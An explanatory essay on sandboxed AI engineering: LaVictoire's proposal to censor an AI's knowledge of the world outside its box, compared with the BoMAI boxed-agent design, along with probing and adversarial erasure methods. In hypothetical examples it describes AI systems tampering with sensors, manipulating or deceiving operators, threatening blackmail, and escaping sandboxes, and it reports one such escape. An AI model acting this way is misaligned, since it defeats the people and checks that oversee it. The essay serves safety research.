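# Sandboxed AI engineering: confining an AI system to an enclosed box and limiting what it learns about the world outside

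## The proposal: an engineer that knows only its box

Sandboxed AI engineering is a proposal for getting physical design work from an AI system that knows very little about the world. The system does engineering or chemistry inside a sealed physical space, the box, while the computer that runs it stands outside. Many safety proposals confine an AI system. In this one, the developers also limit what the system learns about the world outside the box during training, to roughly what a simple and safe model of that world already contains.

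The idea comes from *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a forum post published on 1 February 2017 under the username orthonormal. The account evidently belongs to Patrick LaVictoire, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of very capable AI. The same account posted an introduction to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, in March 2015, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) credits that introduction to LaVictoire.

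LaVictoire credits the idea to an unnamed recent MIRI workshop and notes that it resembles ideas of Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing on nanotechnology. The most likely candidate is a three-day meeting in October 2016. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eight participants, including LaVictoire, and topics such as "censored representations" and "problems for Task AGI" (a Task AGI is a generally capable system that carries out bounded jobs for its operators rather than pursuing some large goal of its own). MIRI held another machine-learning workshop that December, closer to the date of the post, but its listed topics are different.

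The post offers little evidence. It is about 400 words long, drew five comments and reports no experiment. LaVictoire warns that the idea "would need further development" before anyone could tell whether it does anything interesting, and ends by asking whether there is an extremely simple toy example to try on the systems of the day. One comment concedes that the method would not work against extremely capable systems. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) explains that MIRI opened the forum for technical discussion of open research problems, and the post reads like part of that sort of discussion, a suggestion for other researchers to develop or refute.

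### A cabinet with a computer next door

In an invented example, a sealed steel cabinet holds a small chemical reactor, a robot arm, bottles of starting materials, and sensors for temperature, pressure and the composition of the reactor's output. A computer in the next room reads the sensors and sends commands to the arm and the valves. Its task is to raise one chemical's yield, the amount the reactor makes as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give.

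Suppose the yield is 60 percent. The operators expect the system to do what a chemist would, such as try a different temperature, a slower feed or another catalyst. LaVictoire worries that a system capable of fairly general reasoning may find a completely different kind of solution. It might alter its own sensory inputs instead of what the operators wanted altered, a failure that AI safety researchers call wireheading. In the cabinet, that would mean interfering with the composition sensor so that it shows a yield of 95 percent while the actual yield stays at 60.

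The system might also influence people. Suppose technicians use its daily summary to decide which materials to buy and when to stop a run. A summary worded so that they accept a looser definition of yield would raise the yield figure without changing the chemistry. LaVictoire calls this manipulation, meaning that the system influences human psychology when the operators wanted it to affect something else directly.

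Both failures can happen without malice or malfunction. The operators gave the system a number to raise, and its search for ways to raise it will extend beyond chemistry unless something prevents that.

LaVictoire describes the difficulty as getting a solution that "stays conceptually within that domain". The domain is the subject matter the operators had in mind, which is different from the physical space of the box. In the cabinet, the composition sensor is inside the box, but tampering with it is outside the domain of chemistry. Limiting what the system knows about the outside would therefore do little about that kind of wireheading. The limit is more relevant to interference with the yield records on the computer next door, and most relevant to manipulation, since the people are all outside. LaVictoire does not distinguish the domain from the box, and the distinction makes the proposal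 somewhat narrower than the opening of the post suggests.

### Why limit knowledge instead of actions

LaVictoire thinks the obvious remedy, forbidding actions outside the domain, "seems tricky" when nobody can define the domain in closed form, meaning with an exact definition that settles every case. The steel wall defines the robot arm's domain by limiting its reach, but nothing similar separates a daily summary that informs the technicians from one that steers them. The operators want the summary to change what the technicians believe and do, and two summaries with the same facts in a different order could fall on opposite sides of the line. A rule against "manipulative summaries" would still require someone to define "manipulative".

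The proposal therefore limits the knowledge that an action would draw on, rather than the action itself. A plan that works through the technicians' psychology requires predicting how they will react, which requires information about people. If the system has only a crude picture of people, its search cannot distinguish the persuasive summary from the dull one, so the plan never comes up. This approach is attractive because developers do not have to think of each trick in advance. They only need to withhold the knowledge that a whole family of tricks depends on.

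To limit the system's knowledge to its box, developers still have to specify what it may not know, an objection a commenter raised under the post. The proposal is also weak where trial and error can substitute for understanding. If training rewards the system whenever the recorded yield rises after a summary, it can develop a habit of persuasive phrasing without any model of people, much as moths come to match tree bark without any model of birds. Whether this habit would show up as knowledge of people depends on how one looks for it.

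Another objection predates the post. In the 2015 discussion thread *New forum for MIRI research*, a commenter urged MIRI to study a similar idea, superintelligent systems that solve practical engineering problems but lack the social skills to manipulate their operators. Another participant replied that even a mere tool "could return a catastrophic solution that humans might unwittingly implement." The same objection applies to the cabinet, since a system that knows nothing about people can still give them a dangerous compound. Limits on outside knowledge address harm the system might cause deliberately, but its products would still need a separate safety check.

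### What a network holds between input and output

The proposal depends on whether developers can tell what a system knows, which requires a rough understanding of neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Sensor readings go in as a list. The first layer multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's result. In the cabinet, the last layer's output would be valve settings and arm movements. Large networks have billions of parameters, far too many for anyone to set by hand.

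Training sets the parameters. Take a toy network with a single parameter, currently 2, which predicts a reactor's yield by multiplying one sensor reading by that parameter. The reading is 35, so the network predicts 70, but the actual yield is 64. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 36. Calculus gives the rate at which the error grows as the parameter increases, which is 2 × (70 − 64) × 35, or 420. This rate is positive, so lowering the parameter reduces the error. Training lowers it by a small fraction of the rate, say 0.0001 × 420, from 2 to 1.958. The prediction falls to about 68.5 and the error to about 20.5. With a billion parameters, the same calculation gives a billion rates, which together make up the gradient. The gradient points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. It repeats this over a great many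 examples. Nothing in the procedure limits the subjects the network can learn about, so if using some fact about the next room lowers the error, training moves the parameters toward using it.

The network's internal representation is the set of numbers that its middle layers pass along between input and output. Five hundred of these numbers might together encode that the reactor is about to overheat, but because nobody labels them, a person looking at the list wouldn't be able to tell.

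Researchers examine the internal representation with a probe, a small model that they train to read one given fact from it. Suppose they want to know whether the cabinet's network carries information about the lights in the next room. They record the internal representation at several thousand moments, note whether the lights were on each time, train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. If the lights are on half the time, guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, so a probe that is right 95 percent of the time has found the information. A score of 50 percent doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better probe might have found it.

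Networks learn facts that their tasks don't require. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* documented this in 2020 and also showed that a model trained for a harmless task can be turned into a model for a different task that violates privacy. Researchers have since learned to intervene inside far larger models. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, from July 2025, presents a technique that identifies directions in a language model's internal representation corresponding to an unwanted concept and removes them during further training, so that the model learns to rely on other concepts. In one experiment, models trained on insecure code learned to write it without developing the broader misbehaviour that such data can cause. This closely resembles LaVictoire's idea, though changing which concepts a model relies on is more modest than capping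 what it knows.

To impose the cap, LaVictoire borrows a mechanism that Edwards and Storkey proposed in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) to keep sensitive facts about people out of automated decisions. The probe runs during training as an adversary, and the main network learns to make it fail. William Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes the goal as a representation that stays as close as possible to the original but doesn't let anyone predict the sensitive fact. Erasing all knowledge of the outside world could ruin the system's performance at its task, so LaVictoire would erase only what exceeds a baseline model, a simple model of the outside world that the developers accept as safe.

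### Text games, a news feed and a sealed box

LaVictoire gives three example tasks for this approach, which differ a good deal in how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the knowledge the job requires.

The mildest case is a suite of interactive fiction games, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands such as "open the door". The system should play well without understanding human psychology any better than a baseline language model does. LaVictoire suggests testing this by checking whether it can predict text conversations between people. The limit puts the system at a disadvantage when it has to guess what a character will do next, but many of the puzzles are about objects such as keys and lamps.

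The news feed of a social network is a much worse fit. The system should optimise the feed as measured by analytics data (records of what people click, read and share), again without learning psychology beyond a simple baseline. A system that improves those figures has, more or less by definition, become better at predicting or influencing people, so beyond some point the developers would be erasing the ability that the score rewards. The system probably could not perform much better than the baseline.

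Engineering or chemistry in a sealed box escapes most of this conflict, because a catalyst works the same way whoever is in the next room. The cabinet's system needs to know about reaction rates, heat flow and the quirks of its own arm and sensors, but not the staff rota or the street address. A comment under the post adds a condition that the post leaves implicit, that the box holds no humans and no general computing devices. A programmable computer inside the cabinet would make software part of the system's legitimate subject, and what it learned about software would apply equally well to machines outside.

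To check on the system, LaVictoire would "ask it questions about external objects, including the AI's own hardware". The cabinet's network produces valve settings and has no language, so the questions would have to go through probes. These could test whether the network represents how warm the next room is, how long a command takes to arrive, whether that delay varies over the day, and how many processors the computer has. The baseline model might include only that the room stays near 20 °C, the power is steady and commands arrive after a tenth of a second. If a probe can recover from the internal representation how busy the computer was, hour by hour, the network has learned more about its surroundings than the developers agreed to.

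LaVictoire puts the hardware outside the box "for obvious reasons" but does not explain them. The main reason is presumably that if the computer were in the cabinet, the arm could reach the machine that runs the program and stores the yield figures, and the system could study and rebuild it like any other equipment. Moving the computer next door puts it out of the arm's reach but leaves it connected, since it still sends every command and receives every sensor reading.

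## Confining what a system does and confining what it knows

The cabinet's steel wall limits what the system does to the outside world, and erasure limits what it knows about that world. Either limit can hold while the other fails. Most of the published argument about boxed AI concerns limits on what the system does, including a well-known design that includes a theorem.

The limit on action can be stated exactly. Let *a* and *b* be any two sequences of commands that the system could send during a fixed period, such as one run of the reactor, and let *O* be the state of the world outside the box when that period ends. The system acts only inside the box if P(*O* | *a*) = P(*O* | *b*) for every such pair, meaning that its choice of commands doesn't change the probability of any outcome outside. No working system meets this condition strictly. The computer next door draws slightly more power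 for some commands than for others, and the operators read the results. In practice, the operators would accept a short list of outside effects and apply the limit to everything else.

The limit on knowledge concerns information coming in from outside. For a fact about the outside, such as whether the lights next door are on, let *K* be the accuracy of the best probe that developers can train on the system's internal representation, and *B* the accuracy of the baseline model. The system knows only the inside if *K* is no higher than *B* for every outside fact that matters. Neither limit implies the other, because the first definition places no condition on the system's representations and the second places none on its commands.

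### Four cabinets

Suppose a network runs the reactor after training only on the cabinet's own sensor readings, and its developers have erased anything it learned about the next room. Its actions and knowledge are then both confined to the cabinet, which is what LaVictoire wanted.

Suppose the network in the same steel cabinet is replaced with a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The model can still act only inside the cabinet, but it had already learned how hospitals buy drugs and how people respond to flattery before the first experiment.

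Now suppose the original network is back in place, but a plumber has carelessly run the waste pipe into a river. Opening the waste valve early raises the yield, so the network learns in training to open it early, which kills fish downstream. The network affects the outside world even though it has almost no information about that world and no representation of a river.

The last cabinet has the language model, the pipe and an email account, and many commercial AI systems resemble it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticizes laboratories for "making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet". It says companies give AIs access to email and photos because that access makes money.

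The river cabinet does real damage, but blindly, and someone who notices the fish can move the pipe. The sealed cabinet with the language model does no damage until the seal fails, but by then the model already has a great deal of knowledge about whatever it can reach. This seems the best practical argument for wanting both limits, since the wall makes a failure less likely and the knowledge limit affects how bad it would be.

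### A sealed room and a short horizon

The fullest formal treatment of a physical enclosure relies on the first limit alone. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1 that a person enters. They worried that a capable enough learner could secure the maximum reward indefinitely by taking control of whatever, and whoever, supplies the number, a large-scale form of what is called wireheading. They wanted a learner that would gain nothing by doing so.

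BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. (LaVictoire's box is nearly the reverse, with the computer outside and nobody inside.) BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward. BoMAI adds up its reward over a stretch of time called an episode. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step gets zero reward. If nobody presses the button, a time limit ends the episode. The next one begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

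Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60. The last 40 steps score zero, and nothing the operator does after leaving can change the episode's total. BoMAI is "myopic" in that it chooses actions to maximise this total and gives no weight to later episodes. Any effects a plan has through the outside world therefore come too late to increase the total.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room with several sealed layers around the operator, meant to block every known way for information to travel, and with the computer's hardware out of the operator's reach. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. They argue for a cap on how much information could leave during an episode, which is more believable than claiming a perfect seal.

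BoMAI learns how all this works by keeping an enormous collection of world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from the history so far. It adjusts each model's weight according to how well the model predicts, and plans with the one that has the highest weight. In some episodes a human mentor picks the actions instead, with a probability proportional to how much information BoMAI expects to gain. The squares of these probabilities add up to a finite number, so the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward still ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

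### What the theorem needs and what it proves

A world-model can predict everything that happens in the room and still be wrong about what the reward is. One model might define the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. These numbers agree at every step as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so the AI cannot tell from experience which model is right. The difference still affects its behaviour, because under the second model it could gain reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the stored number.

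Cohen and colleagues address this by giving less starting weight to world-models that use more memory during an episode. Each model has a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, for use during an episode, and its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Memory use between episodes is unlimited. Since nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut, a model can stop simulating the outside world during the episode and update it afterwards. A model in which an action affects the same episode's reward through the outside world has to simulate that world during the episode, which should take extra cells.

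If the model needs 20 extra memory cells, it starts with about 12 percent of its rival's weight when β is 0.9, and about one millionth when β is 0.5. Evidence never closes that gap if the two models keep predicting the same observations. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter later refined the penalty in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which also counts the program's internal states, because doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding one memory cell.

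The theorem depends on the assumption that this extra memory is needed. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model.

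With enough experience, the model with the most weight becomes accurate. A severe enough penalty makes it very probable that this model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. By the assumption, an accurate model that small must be benign. So the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches zero. It then has no reason to seek power outside the room, which is the meaning of "unambitious" in the paper.

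The theorem doesn't specify when "some episode" occurs, and the paper gives only informal arguments about what happens before it. It argues that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends the reward, well before it can form elaborate plans about a world it has never observed. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. A harsher penalty also gives the true model less starting weight, which weakens the bound on how much the mentor has to do. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, since its collection of models has to include a correct model of the entire world.

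Their evidence for the memory assumption is thin, as they acknowledge. They took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and compared the number of values describing each task's state with the widest layer of the smallest network that scored above the median. The state sizes range from 2 to 24 and the widths from 8 to 1,600, with larger states generally matched by wider layers. But two walking tasks with the same state size of 24 used widths of 400 and 1,600, so something besides the size of the environment has a large effect on width. Testing the assumption requires comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, and they had found no data on that.

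### An agent that may know everything

BoMAI's design does not limit what the agent knows about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. They give BoMAI unlimited memory between episodes partly so that a world-model can keep track of that world. They want BoMAI to go on doing its task "even if it became omniscient". Finding cities, computers and human psychology in a system's internal representation would mean that LaVictoire's method had failed, but it would not be evidence against BoMAI.

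The two proposals therefore fail in different circumstances. LaVictoire's proposal relies on the system knowing too little about the outside world to interfere with it, even if it has a reason to. BoMAI is meant to have no reason to interfere, however much it knows. If the theorem's assumptions are wrong, BoMAI could have both a reason to interfere and the knowledge to do it.

Inside the room, BoMAI has both the knowledge and a reason to manipulate the operator, because the operator is there and their opinion sets the reward. Cohen published an early version of the proposal as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post that offered cash prizes for useful criticism. In response, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, asked whether the agent would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that it would. Wei Dai also imagined an operator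 asking BoMAI whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would have a reason to answer no, since an operator who rushes to hospital opens the door and ends the reward.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, won $20 for the related point that the operator gets answers that look good to a human, which may not be good answers. Cohen and colleagues responded in 2021 with two variants. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other drops the reward and scores BoMAI on how well its text helps the operator predict real events, using a record of outcomes that BoMAI treats as beyond its influence. Both still depend on a person reading persuasive text from a system whose knowledge of people is unrestricted.

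In another example, BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the box unless it gets a high reward. Its designers think the danger is small, because BoMAI can reach the outside only through the operator, who could walk out and do nothing. A convincing threat also requires knowing what the operator fears losing, and LaVictoire's limit would remove much of that knowledge.

One version of BoMAI needs no operator. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen describes equipment that would read BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, make the protein, measure some property of it and set the reward based on the result. This is very close to LaVictoire's sealed engineering, and it removes the person whom BoMAI could mislead. Cohen adds that this version requires re-examining how well the box is sealed.

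### Safe, but useless

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI system could easily be kept from acting on the world at all by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them, and calls the result "safe, but useless". People want such a system to cure cancer or invent new technology, so it has to produce some output. Even if it is allowed to talk to only one person, that person will end up carrying out steps they don't fully understand, and the system will in effect act on the world through them.

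The usual workaround is to relax the confinement slightly. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes confining a system's "large effects" to a chosen domain and further constraining what the system may do there. In the cabinet example, the operators could keep the arm sealed inside and take out only the finished recipe. This stops the system from interfering while it works, but it moves the safety problem to the recipe, which contains everything useful from the system and possibly something harmful.

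The natural reply is to check the recipe. Checking is easiest in mathematics, and *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes using a boxed system only for mathematically specified problems, with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker questions a much more powerful solver and is very likely to catch a false claim without having to trust the solver. Some engineering claims can be checked almost as reliably. If the cabinet's system reports a yield of 85 percent, technicians in another building can test that figure by running the recipe twenty times with their own instruments.

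Confirming that the recipe has no other effects is harder. A yield test won't reveal a by-product that builds up in kidneys over ten years. If Anyone Builds It compares checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens with "a powerful incentive to find a way to trick you". That comparison fits nanotechnology much better than a list of temperatures and feed rates, though even simple recipes can have effects that nobody thought to test for.

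Limiting a system to mathematics does not always make it safe either. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about a system that only answers whether a statement has a proof. One speaker says that most of the work lies in thinking up theorems, and the other asks whether the system could suggest some. The first replies that this would give it "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence future AI designs. Letting the system suggest theorems, though it sounds harmless, would give it much more control over what people see.

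We can estimate the size of that room in bits. A recipe with five settings, each with 100 possible values, is one choice out of ten billion, which is about 33 bits of information. A protein of 300 amino acids, each drawn from the usual 20, carries about 1,300 bits. Many of the possible proteins might score equally well in the cabinet's test, in which case the score doesn't determine which one the system sends out.

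A system that knows nothing about the outside world can't choose among equally good designs based on what they would do there. It may still send out a dangerous design by accident, but ordinary safety testing exists to catch accidents. If a system with detailed outside knowledge had any reason to, it could choose the dangerous design that the tests are least likely to catch. LaVictoire's limit could therefore make the same tests much more trustworthy.

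Yudkowsky doubts that a short horizon helps much with ambitious designs. Commenting on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, he considers a myopic system asked to design a nanosystem, a machine built at the scale of molecules. Such a machine is useful only if it keeps having good effects far away and much later, so whatever designs it must take those effects into account somewhere, even if its parts are short-sighted. Modest engineering partly escapes this argument because a test inside the box can stand in for the future, which no such test could do for a machine meant to change the world. For example, a coating that survives 2,000 hours of heat and salt spray will probably last for years on a bridge, and the system doesn't need to model the bridge.

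But even the coating needs a specification, and if the operators ask for resistance to salt, they tell the system something about where people will use the coating. The more closely a design has to fit the outside world, the more the operators have to tell the system about that world.

A boxed system can also affect the outside world through what its operator comes to believe. In a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai suggested that BoMAI might win its reward by teaching the operator a persuasive but mistaken view of the world, which the operator then spreads. A defender of the design conceded that nobody can rule out side effects, since "these side effects are the only reason it's useful", but argued that a harmful one is unlikely when nothing selects for it. That argument is reasonable, but it gives little reassurance about a system far more persuasive than anyone the operator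 has met.

### A simulated box and a real laboratory

The difference between confining what a system does and confining what it knows is clearest when the box is simulated. The reactor in such a box is only a program, to which the system sends commands. LaVictoire's suite of text games works the same way, with imaginary doors and lamps in place of valves.

The limit on action then depends on software. A simulated arm and the computer's real files are both data on one machine, and only the isolation between programs keeps commands meant for the arm from reaching the files. Such isolation can fail even at a leading laboratory. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

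The limit on knowledge may be easier to keep, because programmers decide what the simulation contains. A speculative forum post, *What other methods are there that would in principle allow iteration?*, argues that a simulation changes the problem from stopping an AI getting out to stopping information getting in. A reactor simulation built from reaction rates and heat flow need not contain any information about people. The text games limit knowledge poorly because they use a human language and describe human characters, so a system can learn a lot about people without sending any commands beyond the game.

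A sealed laboratory run by a model trained on the internet is the opposite case. Its walls can keep the robot arms in and keep local information out, such as who is on shift today or how hot the computer next door is running. But the model already knows in general how people make decisions, how computers work and how laboratories order supplies, and the walls can't remove that knowledge. When it writes a summary for the technicians, it can guess which wording will please a tired chemist without knowing the chemist's name. To limit that kind of knowledge, developers would have to erase it after training or leave it out of the training data. The second option is the idea behind STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics.

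## Knowing too much: how it is measured and erased

A cap on outside knowledge depends on measuring that knowledge accurately. LaVictoire would allow the network anything the baseline model already supplies, so the measurement should cover only the excess, which is anything more that a probe can read about the outside from the network's internal representation. The obvious method, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, can miss an excess completely, and researchers have since found a better one. Erasing the excess is harder than measuring it, though the methods have improved a good deal since 2025.

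### A hundred questions about the next room

Suppose the operators write 100 yes-or-no questions about things outside the cabinet, such as whether the lights next door are on and whether the corridor door is open. The baseline model gets 60 right. The operators then train a probe on the baseline's answers and the network's internal representation, and it gets 75 right. The network supplied enough information for 15 more right answers.

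Counting right answers is crude because it ignores confidence. Researchers often give a probe a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits for each question, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true answer. The penalty is 1 bit for a coin-flip guess and zero for a correct answer given with certainty. A baseline that is right 60 percent of the time, with 60 percent confidence, scores 0.74 bits for a right answer and 1.32 for a wrong one, or 0.97 on average. A probe that is right 75 percent of the time, with 75 percent confidence, averages 0.81. The difference of 0.16 bits per question is the probe's excess knowledge over the baseline.

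The probe can get the same number of right answers from two networks that differ a lot on this measure. Suppose a second network lets the probe answer 38 of the questions with certainty and doesn't help with the other 62. The probe gets those 38 right plus 60 percent of the rest, which is again about 75. But its average log loss falls to 0.60 bits, so the excess is 0.37 bits, more than twice the first network's. If the 38 questions are all about where the technicians are, the operators should worry far more than they would from the score of 75 alone. They would have to check the questions one by one to find out which ones the probe can answer with certainty.

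### Why mutual information gives the wrong answer

Information theory already has a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, called mutual information. If *S* is the outside fact and *R* is the internal representation, it is

I(*R*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *R*),

where H(*S*) is the average uncertainty about the fact in bits, and H(*S* | *R*) is the uncertainty left to an ideal predictor that sees the representation. The trouble is that the ideal predictor has unlimited computing power.

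Suppose the cabinet's temperature reading shifts slightly whenever the air conditioning next door switches on. An untrained network that copies its sensor readings into its internal representation keeps all their information about the air conditioning. Training can't raise the mutual information further, because processing the readings can't add information about the air conditioning. The network would therefore get the highest possible score for outside knowledge without having learned anything.

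Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to a reader who can't break it. Xu and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes (which can only add up weighted numbers) or all neural networks of a certain size. They define

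H_V(*S* | *R*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*S* | *R*) over all predictors *f* in V,

I_V(*R* → *S*) = H_V(*S*) − H_V(*S* | *R*).

The first line is the log loss from the hundred questions, for the best probe in the family V. The second is usable information, which is how much that loss falls when the probe is given the representation. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

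Computation can create usable information, as when a message is decrypted or a network layer turns a faint wobble into a clean signal that a simple probe can read. This matches the ordinary sense in which a network learns something from readings it already had. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate when the representation contains hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for usable information that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves the bound.

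The operators still have to choose the family of probes. Linear probes miss a fact that the network stores in a nonlinear form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a representation as having high total information about the fact but little usable information. Very powerful probes can extract a fact that the network hasn't worked out. Given a plain copy of the sensor readings, a large enough probe could learn to detect the wobble by itself, and the operators would wrongly conclude that the network had learned about the air conditioning.

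Researchers don't agree on which family of probes to use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deliberately avoid naming a correct one and cite arguments for both simple and complex families. For safety, a false alarm seems less harmful than a miss, which favours strong probes. But a false alarm can also do harm, because training would then erase something the network may need for its chemistry.

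### What the network adds to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline model's score from a probe's score can miss information that is useful only in combination with what the baseline knows. Suppose the baseline has a timetable for the lights next door. The lights are on half the time, and the timetable is right 90 percent of the time. The network's internal representation records only whether the lights are currently departing from the timetable. This is useless without the timetable, so a probe of the representation alone scores 50 percent. Anyone with both the timetable and the representation could predict the lights every time, but the subtraction gives −40 points, which makes the representation look very safe.

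The simple rule that the probe's accuracy *K* must be no higher than the baseline's accuracy *B* therefore passes a network that it ought to fail. Hewitt and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the baseline to both probes. Let *G* be the baseline's output. Their measure, conditional usable information, is

I_V(*R* → *S* | *G*) = H_V(*S* | *G*) − H_V(*S* | *G*, *R*).

In practice, one probe receives the baseline's output followed by a row of zeros, and the other receives the same output followed by the representation. The difference between their scores is what the representation adds. For the lights, the first probe is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the second with none, so the excess is 0.47 bits. A linear probe would miss this excess because no weighted sum of the two inputs can reverse the timetable's prediction whenever the representation signals a departure.

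Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, an early language model whose first layer gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. They used that layer as the baseline and measured information about parts of speech in the two layers above it. With subtraction, the score fell from 0.20 bits in the middle layer to 0.16 in the top one. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from information the baseline already had. In RoBERTa, a larger model, conditional probing found information about parts of speech beyond the baseline in much deeper layers than subtraction did.

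In principle, conditional probing never gives a lower figure than subtraction, because a probe given both inputs can ignore the baseline. With limited data, however, its estimate can come out lower. For sentence sentiment, ELMo's middle layer scored 0.18 bits with subtraction and 0.17 with conditional probing.

LaVictoire does not choose between the two calculations in *Censoring out-of-domain representations*. The conditional calculation is safer, because a network that may know everything in the baseline can combine that knowledge with whatever else it has learned.

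### Training against an adversary

To reduce the excess, LaVictoire turns to the method that Edwards and Storkey designed for fair decisions. They wanted, for instance, a classifier that predicts a person's income without relying on gender. Deleting the gender column from the data isn't enough, because other columns are correlated with it.

Their system has four networks. The encoder turns the input *X* into the internal representation *R*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *X* from *R*. The predictor tries to work out the answer to the task, *Y*, from *R*, and the adversary tries to work out the sensitive fact, *S*. In the cabinet, *X* would be the sensor readings, *Y* might be whether the yield is about to rise, and *S* might be whether the lights next door are on. A single loss combines their results:

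*L* = α*C* + β*D* + γ*E*.

*C* is the decoder's average squared error and *E* is the predictor's error. *D* measures the adversary's success as the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true value of *S*. If the adversary always assigns the true value a probability of 95 percent, *D* is about −0.05. If it always assigns 50 percent, *D* is about −0.69, so a lower *D* means the fact is better hidden. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

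Let θ stand for the parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor, and φ for those of the adversary. Training looks for

min over θ, max over φ, of *L*(θ, φ).

The two sides take turns:

1. On one small random batch of examples, training moves φ in the direction that raises *L*. Only *D* depends on φ, so the adversary gets better at reading the sensitive fact.
2. On the next batch, training moves θ in the direction that lowers *L*. The encoder changes to make the fact harder to read, while still serving the decoder and the predictor.
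3. The process repeats, with the adversary now facing a changed representation.

(The update lines in the printed algorithm swap some symbols, so these steps follow the minimax equation.) LaVictoire calls the second step "reversing the sign of the backprop". The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with the opposite sign, so its updates worsen the adversary's performance instead of improving it.

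Without *C* and *E*, the encoder could defeat the adversary by producing the same representation for every input, which hides everything. With them, the result is sensitive to how good the adversary is. Edwards and Storkey found that a very good adversary leaves the encoder with weak gradients and a very bad one leaves it with uninformative gradients. They sometimes got better results by pausing updates to the adversary while its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90 percent, and to the encoder's side while the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60 percent. The second rule resembles LaVictoire's cap, since it pauses erasure once the adversary is doing badly enough. But they used it to stabilize training, and it also pauses learning of the task.

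Edwards and Storkey tested the method on two public datasets. *Adult* has 45,222 census records with 102 attributes each, and the task was to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year while hiding their gender. *Diabetes* has about 100,000 American hospital records with 235 attributes each, and the task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted while hiding their race. They scored each classifier by taking its accuracy and subtracting *t* times its discrimination. Discrimination is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. With *t* at 1, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy and a 10-point gap would score 70.

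For each dataset, they tried 100 settings of their method and 100 of an earlier clustering method, then repeated this on five random splits of the data. Their method scored better on both datasets at every value of *t* from 0 to 3. The difference was statistically significant for most values of *t* on *Adult* and for values up to about 2 on *Diabetes*. On *Adult*, raising β relative to γ steadily reduced discrimination up to a point, after which more weight on the adversary made little difference.

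Another experiment used 10,168 photographs of faces. The system learned to remove text printed over a face without training on pairs of the same photograph with and without the text. That would help in the cabinet, where the operators could never record the same moment with the lights both on and off.

The scores on *Adult* and *Diabetes* measure the classifier's decisions, though, while LaVictoire's cap applies to the representation. A classifier can treat two groups alike even when a probe could still read the group from the representation.

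### Probes that arrive after training

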